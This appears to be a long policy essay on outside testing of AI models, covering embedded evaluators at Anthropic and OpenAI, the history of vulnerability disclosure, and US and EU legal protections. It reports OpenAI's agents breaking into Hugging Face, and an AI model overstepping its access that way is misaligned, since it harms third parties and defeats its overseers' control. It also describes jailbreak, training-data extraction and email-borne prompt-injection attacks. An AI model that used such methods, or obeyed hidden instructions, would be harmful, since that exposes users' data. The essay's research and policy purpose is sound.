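METR has much more freedom at Anthropic than any evaluator has at OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's four evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and that none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the outside team and chooses which employees they may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"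 doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. Under Apollo's terms, it can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest employees it would like to meet, but OpenAI selects them. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

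By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating one part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that this was only the initial access, that Meinke had misrepresented it, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither man named a specific request OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to judge between them. The dispute matters because training records alone can't settle one of the four claims Apollo is supposed to check, that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use.

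### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports is the best illustration so far of what this kind of access is worth. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR examined the argument using non-public material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published an updated review alongside the original in May and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

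On October 20, METR published a review of a different claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. Anthropic had announced METR's employee-level access only five days earlier, so METR must have done most of this work under older terms. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

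METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which an outsider with an ordinary account could not have found out. But METR's readers can't see the examples either, so they have to take its word for it.

The same thing happened in November, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate drew on unreleased Anthropic models, which outsiders could not have tested. METR also said that Anthropic's redactions removed some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,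 especially regrets the loss of METR's analysis of what might slow progress down, which would be useful to anyone trying to predict what comes next.

Access also helps little if evaluators can't get through the material. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in total and so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers said these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

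### From evaluation to audit

If the public can't see the evidence evaluators rely on, it needs other reasons to trust them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed attempt to provide those reasons. Miles Brundage, its lead author, and his colleagues start from the way companies already give financial auditors access to their records. They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would need deep but secure access to non-public information.

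An audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes decisions about safety. The proposal lists four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, since a company can change a model within days of an audit.

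The paper proposes four levels of assurance to show how much an audit proves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This was the best existing practice in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for every frontier developer. At the second level, which the paper sets as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do a third- or fourth-level audit.

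OpenAI's November agreements look closer to the first level, because each covers a limited set of claims, tests or training runs. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to the second.

Under the proposal, a nonprofit body with government-approved standards could also withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The public might see only a summary or a redacted report, but the company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report.

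Brundage and his colleagues also call for safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. The protection must also not create a "liability gap", presumably meaning harm that nobody is held responsible for. The 2024 safe harbor proposal spelled out what a researcher had to do, but under the auditing proposal somebody still has to establish the best practices. If these are written for professional auditors, an artist who tests an image generator at home may be unable to meet them.

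Several people who wrote the paper work at METR, Apollo or Transluce. They know the practical problems firsthand, but their organizations could also get more work if companies adopted the plan.

### Favoritism and money

A company that chooses its own evaluators can choose friendly ones. On September 18, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions, which are that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that the two should have no other significant business together, and that no payment should depend on the findings.

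Accenture does not appear to meet the condition about other business. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025 and helps other firms adopt Anthropic's tools. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for the evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. An unfavorable report could damage Accenture's own business. Anthropic accepts that in the long run the money for evaluations should come from pooled or government sources, but NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict of interest.

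METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it isn't fully detached from them. Donors and other funders committed about $71 million to it in six months of 2026. METR has disclosed that free use of the companies' products and access to their unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship". It shares a research center with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with them. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

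Defenders of the arrangement can point to METR, which said in May that Anthropic's report did not support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company and be invited back, but it is only one case. If a company quietly dropped a critic, the public might never hear about it.

Some ties between testers and companies are also hard to avoid. The field has only a few dozen organizations worldwide, and people who understand these systems well have often worked with the companies that build them. The auditing proposal's rules on disclosure and waiting periods are meant to manage such ties rather than eliminate them.

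Embedded evaluators also depend on employees, who know where the problems are. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI accused them of breaking clear policies on sensitive information, and that they dispute the accusation. Either way, OpenAI employees now have a reason to be careful around evaluators.

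Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in the largest banks, though a bank doesn't pick its inspectors or decide how long they stay.

### Flaws outside the brief

Even a completely independent evaluator can miss flaws that nobody asked it to look for. All four of OpenAI's November agreements concern alignment and the safeguards around it. SecureBio is reviewing a chapter on weapons. METR has more freedom at Anthropic, but its reviews there have dealt with misalignment and automated research. These are reasonable priorities for people worried about catastrophe, but they would not have led anyone to the artist's discovery that Midjourney's image generator copied other artists' work, or to the poor answers some chatbots give people in a mental-health crisis.

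Supporters could reply that companies can widen testers' briefs. The auditing proposal includes self-harm and other social effects, and Faculty's assignment at Anthropic is broad enough to cover many kinds of misuse. But a brief can only list flaws that somebody has already thought of, and a few dozen organizations can't anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of users will notice in their own languages and professions.

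Controlled access and open testing are compatible, and Brundage and his colleagues want both. An embedded evaluator can read training records that outsiders won't see, and her work doesn't require the company to ban outside testing. The two conflict when a company uses its chosen evaluators as a reason to keep everyone else out. Even if our researcher with her 200 Zulu requests were accepted into OpenAI's red-team network, she would have to wait for OpenAI to commission a project on Zulu.

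## The case for researchers setting the norm by testing and publishing

Some advocates of outside testing would tell her not to wait for permission. She should run the test carefully, send the company her eleven answers, tell it when she will publish, and publish on that date. If enough researchers did this, companies would come to expect such reports, find it easier to work with the people who send them, and then start permitting the tests. These advocates point to software security, where people published flaws for years before most companies invited anyone to look for them.

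### Publishing first

In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list about security holes in the Unix operating system. He disliked how existing institutions handled flaws, especially the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passed reports to vendors, the companies that made the software. Bugtraq's subscribers could post without anyone's consent. The list's moderator, Aleph One, welcomed patches and warnings in *Usage guidelines for BUGTRAQ* (1996), as well as "exploit programs", meaning working code that uses a flaw to break into a system.

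A 1999 article from USENIX, a computing association, set out the case against reporting flaws quietly to the vendor. The person who reports a flaw may not be the first to find it, and attackers sometimes have working exploits months or years earlier. Exploits had also surfaced while vendors were still preparing patches.

In February 1999 Bugtraq's moderator, Aleph One (1999), advised people who found a flaw to contact the vendor before publishing. In *Administrivia*, he suggested giving the vendor a week or two to reply, then a reasonable time to fix the flaw, and extending the deadline in good faith if the vendor asked. But he preferred people who posted without telling the vendor to people who kept quiet.

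Vendors complained that people who found flaws ignored an "unwritten" standard of advance notice. In June 2000, a researcher using the name rain forest puppy responded by writing a standard down, in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (rain forest puppy, 2000), and inviting others to use it. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000) followed in October and drew on more than 400 suggestions. It gave the vendor five working days to answer the first email and required an update at least every five working days after that. In it, rain forest puppy told vendors who wanted more than five days that technically they weren't entitled to any. A vendor could still have as long as it reasonably needed if it stayed in touch, but the finder might publish if it went silent.

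That same month, CERT/CC (2000) also set a deadline, announcing that it would publish every reported vulnerability after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, except in unusual cases. It would not distribute exploits. It said that without responsible disclosure, finders often felt they had to publish "in an attempt to coerce the vendors into addressing the problem". This is good evidence for the view that practice comes first, because an established institution adopted a deadline and cited the behavior of people who were already publishing. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the 45-day rule.

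### Vendors push back

In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), Microsoft's security response manager, blamed five recent computer worms, including Code Red and Nimda, partly on people who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. All five worms used flaws covered by such instructions, and some copied the published code down to the file names. Culp wanted people who found flaws to tell the vendor, wait for the patch and then describe the danger without explaining how to exploit the flaw. The next month he announced a coalition to put this into practice, according to Schneier (2001) in *Crypto-Gram*.

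Culp's evidence counts against publishing exploit code, but it has little bearing on deadlines. Culp himself says that vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year earlier, and that few users had installed them.

The security researchers Christey and Wysopal (2002) then tried to write a formal standard, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. It proposed duties for both sides, such as a vendor's duty to accept reports from people who weren't its customers. They submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, but withdrew it a month later because members objected that it did not deal with technical protocols (McWilliams, 2002).

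On July 19, 2002, someone called Phased posted a link on Bugtraq to a program that gave any user full control of Hewlett-Packard's Tru64 Unix system. Phased belonged to SnoSoft, a loose group of researchers that had been talking to HP and said it had not meant to release the code. Ten days later, an HP vice president warned SnoSoft that it could face fines of up to $500,000 and five years in prison. *Security warning draws DMCA threat* (McCullagh, 2002) described this as apparently the first use of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to stifle computer security research. SnoSoft's co-founder said that HP had known about the flaw for some time and never fixed it.

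HP withdrew its threat within the week, saying that the letter did not reflect its policy and promising that it would "not use the DMCA to stifle research" (The Register, *HP withdraws DMCA threat*, 2002). The promise was an informal legal safe harbor, and HP made it only after someone had published without permission and the press had reported the threat.

The two sides still had no common rule. In July 2002, a group that thought Bugtraq had gotten worse started a rival list called Full-Disclosure. Eight years later, Google (2010) wrote that there was "no particular consensus" on which approach was safer for users.

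### Google's ninety days

For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors set the timetable for fixing flaws. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Google launched Project Zero in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, including other companies'. Vendors had 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published it. After it published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time, the team added a 14-day grace period (MacRumors, *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015). It has changed its rules several times since.

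| In force from | When Project Zero publishes the technical details |
|---|---|
| 2014 | After 90 days, or sooner if a fix is out |
| February 2015 | The same, with up to 14 more days if the vendor has scheduled a patch |
| January 2020 | After 90 days by default, even if the vendor fixes the flaw sooner |
| 2021 | 30 days after the fix, or at 90 days if there is no fix |
| July 2025 | The same, but the team announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw |
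| November 2026 | After 90 days, fixed or not, with no grace period |
| February 2, 2027 | After 60 days |
| January 3, 2028 | After 30 days |

The 2021 rule rewarded vendors that met the deadline. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a vendor that patches on day 83 and has the details published 30 days later, on day 113. Since November 2026, that vendor has had only a week between its patch and publication.

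By 2018 people were treating 90 days' notice as the standard. That year an Israeli company, CTS Labs, gave the chipmaker AMD 24 hours' notice before announcing flaws in its processors. Tom's Hardware's *CTS Labs Speaks* contrasted this with the usual 90 days and said many people would call such conduct unfair. No law required CTS Labs to wait, but it still had to explain itself, and it argued that there was little point in waiting because AMD would need many months to fix the flaws.

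### What a deadline does to a vendor's costs

A made-up example shows why a deadline can work. A vendor learns of a flaw on day 0. It can take engineers off other projects and release a fix on day 60 for $200,000, or put the fix in a scheduled update on day 180 for $50,000. If it waits, attackers have a 10% chance of finding the flaw on their own during the extra 120 days, which would cost the vendor $400,000, so the risk costs $40,000 on average. If the details become public before the fix, emergency work and lost customers cost another $5,000 a day.

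| Finder's deadline | Fix on day 60 | Fix on day 180 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $90,000 |
| 90 days | $200,000 | $510,000 |
| 30 days | $350,000 | $800,000 |

Without a deadline, the vendor saves $110,000 by waiting. Its users are at risk for four more months, and the vendor doesn't pay for most of their losses. A 90-day deadline makes waiting much more expensive for the vendor, because the flaw would be public for 90 days before the update. The vendor therefore fixes it by day 60, and the finder never has to publish an unfixed flaw.

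The 30-day deadline also makes a quick fix cheaper for the vendor, but users are exposed for 30 days unless the vendor learns to work faster. If a flaw can't be fixed, a deadline only adds the harm from exposure. This matters for AI because some model flaws may be difficult or impossible to fix.

### Whether publication speeds up patches

The best-known study of real vendors is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010). They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to estimate how likely a vendor was to release a patch at any given moment, before and after the flaw became public. Disclosure raised that likelihood by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than others.

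This is a large effect, but the study was not an experiment. Finders choose when to publish, and some may do so because they know a patch is close, which would make the effect of publication look larger than it is.

Project Zero's own figures also support this case. By July 2025 it had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws that were either fixed or still open, and had published only 95 of them without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But these figures have no comparison group. Project Zero also concedes that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from vendors taking longer to fix flaws reported by others.

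Judging by the 2026 figures, the 30-day rule will probably be hard to meet. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 closed reports from the year as of November 3, and vendors had closed only 19 of them within 30 days. Six other reports had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them for Google's own Android and Pixel products. However, these vendors had a 90-day deadline, so some may have had no reason to finish within 30 days.

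Project Zero is shortening its disclosure deadline because AI has made it harder to keep flaws secret. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that it expects attackers to find them faster too. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. The security researcher Himanshu Anand did this in 30 minutes with a language model, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. When Anand reported a flaw in an online store in April 2026, he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks.

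In terms of the worked example, the chance that attackers find the flaw first has risen well above 10%. At 50%, waiting would cost the vendor $250,000, so it would have reason to hurry even without a deadline.

### Bounties and promises not to sue

Netscape started one of the first bug bounties in October 1995, a few weeks after two Berkeley graduate students published a serious weakness in its browser's encryption. Most large companies took much longer. In 2000, rain forest puppy's policy still discouraged payment, partly because it could look like extortion, and asked vendors for public credit instead. Microsoft began paying bounties in 2013, thirteen years after CERT/CC set its deadline.

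Standard safe-harbor wording came later still. In 2018 Dropbox published a disclosure policy promising not to sue good-faith researchers and invited other companies to copy the text. HackerOne released its security statement in 2022, the year the Justice Department announced its policy on good-faith research. In July 2026 agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan issued joint guidance on running disclosure programs, including safe-harbor language, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

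The order of events fits the view that pressure came before permission, but it doesn't prove that the pressure produced the permission. By the 2010s criminals and governments were also paying for flaws, which gave companies another reason to pay. Official backing also helped. In *Re*, Christey (2007) explained that he had left both RFPolicy and his own failed draft out of some advice to vendors because vendors were more likely to listen to the Department of Homeland Security than to a pseudonymous author.

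Company terms have also been slow to change. Bugtraq's subscribers were publishing 25 years before Dropbox wrote its promise, so an AI researcher who expects her example to change company terms may have to wait a long time.

### AI researchers who told, waited and published

Several teams have tested AI systems and published the flaws they found. In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They had used an automated search to find strings of odd-looking text that made chatbots answer harmful requests. They ran the search on freely downloadable models, but the strings also worked on products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The team told the companies before publishing, and the companies blocked the strings in the paper but did not stop this kind of attack in general.

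Nasr, Carlini and colleagues followed the software custom of waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw. They found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it sometimes stopped and printed text it had memorized in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on November 28. Soon afterward, OpenAI responded in part by having ChatGPT answer such requests with a notice that they might violate the company's content policy or terms of use.

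A third case went better. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, published in March 2024 by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, showed how to recover part of a commercial model's internal parameters by sending it ordinary queries. The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting parameters from some of its models, and they told other companies whose services were vulnerable. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder.

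The old custom of giving a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it applies most easily to ordinary security flaws in AI products. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw in the Copilot assistant that let an attacker steal a company's data by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. Aim Labs published in June, about five months later, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

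These cases show that researchers can give notice and publish without ending up in court. They are much weaker evidence that companies will then permit such testing. Three years after the repeated-word attack, OpenAI's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI did widen its safe harbor in January 2024, but only after Longpre and colleagues asked it to.

Researchers can reasonably complain of a double standard, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. For reports made from January 2027, the company aims to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or sooner if a patch is out. It gives no such date to outsiders who report flaws in its own systems. Anthropic's reason for the shorter deadline, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given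 30-day patch deadlines*, is that a bug one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another". The same is probably true of many jailbreaks, which people can also search for automatically.

OpenAI is more consistent. OpenAI leaves the timetable open by default when it reports flaws to other companies.

### Harm before a fix

Simon Richter, a subscriber to the Full-Disclosure list, stated the main objection when the list began. In *Re*, Richter (2002) warned that attackers could start using a newly published flaw while it was four in the morning where the vendor worked.

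Project Zero replies that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers. Publication usually reveals only one of several flaws needed for an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably find another way in. Vendors also tend to release a patch soon after missing the deadline. An earlier study by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that published flaws without a patch attracted fewer attacks on average than flaws with one. It also found that patching a previously secret flaw set off a burst of attacks, perhaps because a patch can show attackers where the flaw is.

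This reply is weaker for jailbreaks, since anyone can copy a working prompt into a chatbot. A finder can follow CERT/CC's example and publish the flaw without the exploit. Our researcher could report that eleven of her 200 Zulu requests succeeded and keep the wording to herself. But readers could still try Zulu, and other researchers couldn't fully check her result. When CTS Labs withheld the technical details of the AMD flaws, journalists likewise had no way to judge its claims.

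Deadlines can also wear out the people who fix flaws. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned after Project Zero's latest change that software maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". Project Zero is phasing in the new deadline partly because vendors said some of them might stop trying if it took effect immediately and they could not meet it. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys thought the vendors' worry was fair, but said the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*.

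### Who can afford to go first

HP's retreat is encouraging, but others who found flaws fared worse. In 2001 Adobe persuaded the Justice Department to prosecute Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had written software to unscramble Adobe's electronic books. Prosecutors dropped the charges in exchange for his testimony against his employer. Ed Felten, a Princeton professor, was threatened with a lawsuit for exposing weaknesses in a scheme for marking music files. People who gave in quietly to such threats left no public record, so the known cases probably make publishing look safer than it was.

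Supporters can answer that established people should go first and make it safer for everyone else. Google did roughly this when it put its name and lawyers behind a 90-day deadline. Several of the researchers behind the repeated-word attack also worked at Google DeepMind. If OpenAI had closed their accounts, they would still have had jobs and other models to study, whereas a doctoral student might lose a year's work.

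A student could also ask someone else to submit the report. In 2000, CERT/CC's policy was to give the vendor the finder's name unless the finder asked it not to, and rain forest puppy and Phased used pseudonyms. This was fairly safe for them because they were testing software on their own machines, where the vendor couldn't watch them or take the software away. An AI company usually has a record of every request, so if the Zulu researcher sends in her eleven answers through a third party, the company may still be able to find her account with a quick search.

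## The case for protecting or requiring outside testing by law

People who want legislation start by pointing out that a company could promise not to punish the Zulu researcher for her test and later change its mind. They can point to what happened to researchers who studied social media. Twitter ended free access to its data feed in February 2023, and in August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow what was spreading on Facebook. American researchers could do little about either decision.

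A legislature could remove the liability that testers face, though companies could still close testers' accounts. It could require companies to give researchers access. It could also require companies to have independent testers examine their systems, even if no outsider asks to. Governments have tried each approach to some extent, mostly for social media or security research, and AI testers have so far gained only partial protection.

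### What federal prosecutors have agreed not to charge

The best-known legal protection for American testers is a policy for prosecutors rather than a law. In *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, published on May 19, 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, researchers must access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", try to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer.

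A prosecutor could reasonably say that a tester who gets a chatbot to write a racist job reference has not found a security flaw.

A less famous part of the policy may help her more. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains that the department will also decline to prosecute most people who have only exceeded what a contract allows. The policy's examples include using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them and creating fictional accounts on housing or hiring sites, which is how some researchers test for discrimination. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from her own account has usually only broken a contract. Federal prosecutors should therefore decline to charge her under this statute, whether or not they consider her work security research.

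A researcher would have a weaker defense if a company closed her account and she came back under another name, because she could no longer say that she had only broken a rule while using a service open to her. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, the Justice Department's comments give weight to technical barriers as well as contracts.

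Mondaq also warns researchers against relying on the policy, because it doesn't affect civil claims and a company can still sue. State prosecutors have their own computer-crime laws. The department can also revise its policy as easily as OpenAI can revise its terms, so the argument that only law is binding applies to this policy too. The department now keeps the 2022 announcement in an archive of material that may be outdated, although archiving a press release doesn't repeal a policy.

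### The petition for AI research

Supporters of AI testing have also asked for a legal exemption. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans getting around digital locks. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) describes a petition by Jonathan Weiss for an exemption covering research on generative AI.

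The petition initially focused on bias, but its supporters then argued for covering wider "trustworthiness" research, including tests for output that is biased, sexually explicit or infringes copyright. The Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, argued that the exemption would be narrow enough because it would apply only to computer programs and to good-faith research under stated conditions, much like exemptions the office had already granted. HackerOne and Senator Mark Warner supported the request. Cohen's *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner’s Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming* quotes a letter in which Warner called the research "essential to ensuring public safety and equity."

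The council's filing came with a statement from Tim Boucher, who researches online trust and safety. He urged the office to protect red teaming for harms other than security flaws, and he wrote that a service had banned him earlier that year for such work.

Opponents answered that the exemption was too broad and rested on a "sparse, undeveloped record", according to IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*. They also accused supporters of a "belated" attempt to stretch the existing exemption for security research to cover generative models. The complaint about the record had some merit, because petitioners have to show that Section 1201 itself is likely to hinder lawful uses. Several people had run into trouble while testing AI, but it was much harder to show that Section 1201 had caused it.

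The office rejected the petition in October 2024 for essentially that reason. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office as Register of Copyrights, found that the harms supporters described "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she considered the trustworthiness of AI important but thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to address it. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, accepted her advice.

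Boucher's case shows her reasoning most clearly. Losing his account stopped him, and an exemption from Section 1201 would not have restored it. Levy, in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*, quotes the rule's conclusion that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns".

So the office placed the obstacle outside Section 1201, though "third-party control" covers more than terms of service. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a user even if its terms don't mention testing. This supports the argument by Longpre and colleagues that testers need protection for their accounts. It also suggests that the waiver of Section 1201 claims in their legal safe harbor would matter less than the safe harbor's other promises.

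Some supporters were fairly pleased with the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that, besides its finding about platforms, the office indicated that several common techniques do not violate Section 1201 on their own, including jailbreak prompts, prompt injection (slipping instructions into material that a model reads) and opening a new account after losing the old one. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* welcomes the lower legal risk but says the ruling fell short of the protection HackerOne had asked for. A court could still read the statute differently, and the office's view on new accounts gives no protection under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

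The Register of Copyrights has to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. Law360 reports that NTIA's recommendation differed from the Register's. In its letter to the Copyright Office, NTIA (2024) discussed the proposal under the heading "AI Trustworthiness Research", the term used by the proposal's supporters.

Petitions for new exemptions in the next round were due on August 24, 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office has sorted them into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The office's overview identifies only the classes concerning repair, so it's unclear from the overview whether a new AI petition is pending. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, and opponents' on February 22, 2027. If nobody asked for an AI exemption by the August deadline, the next regular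 opportunity will come in about three years.

Security researchers are in a better position. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists their exemption among those up for renewal, and the Register intends to recommend renewing all of them except one on medical devices. If renewed, the security researchers' exemption would run until October 2030.

### Europe's right to data

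If the main obstacle is a company's control of its own service, the obvious legal remedy is to require the company to give outside researchers access. The European Union has done this for social media. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them.

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. To get internal data, a researcher applies to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its European base. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can keep the data secure and promise to publish her results free of charge. Her project must also concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. The platform can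 ask the regulator to change the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator decides. She can get publicly visible data without the regulator's approval or a post at a research organization, though most of the other conditions still apply.

The Commission has enforced the second route. It opened an investigation of X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, and two years later fined the company €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. This was the first fine under the Act. The Commission objected, among other things, that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for example by scraping it. In October 2025 it also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data.

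The X decision is the best evidence for relying on law, because a regulator treated a restrictive term as part of an offense. Voluntary appeals had never had that effect on X. But Article 40 covers access to data, while AI testers mostly need permission to probe systems. A researcher might use it to collect the public posts that X's chatbot, Grok, has written, but it would not entitle her to send Grok 200 requests for bomb-making instructions. Article 40 also doesn't cover the many AI products that don't belong to a designated platform.

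### The European code for AI models

The EU's AI Act comes closer. It requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by attacking them, but it doesn't require outside testers. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Marietje Schaake, who helped lead the drafting, had signed the 2024 open letter asking companies for safe harbors.

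The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks companies to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as another that has already passed, or if the company searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

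After release, the company must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or for publishing their findings. This protection is stronger than any that American companies have offered researchers. It covers both lawsuits and account closures, so it combines the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

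In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but under the Code the company "cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days" unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. Thirty business days is about six weeks, half the usual wait in the 2024 proposal.

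This would probably not protect the Zulu researcher. The Code lets each company publish criteria and choose among applicants, and the promise covers the evaluators that company admits. The promise also concerns systemic risks, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Bomb-making instructions might qualify if they were dangerous enough, but an image generator that copies artists' work would not.

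Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls outside evaluation mandatory in the final text, after earlier talk of removing it. The requirement applies only to companies that sign the Code, which the drafters' introduction in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* describes as a "voluntary tool" for complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed must comply with the Act some other way, and the Commission can fine any company that doesn't comply, so signatories have a good reason to follow the Code. But the Code gives evaluators no right to sue a company that retaliates against them.

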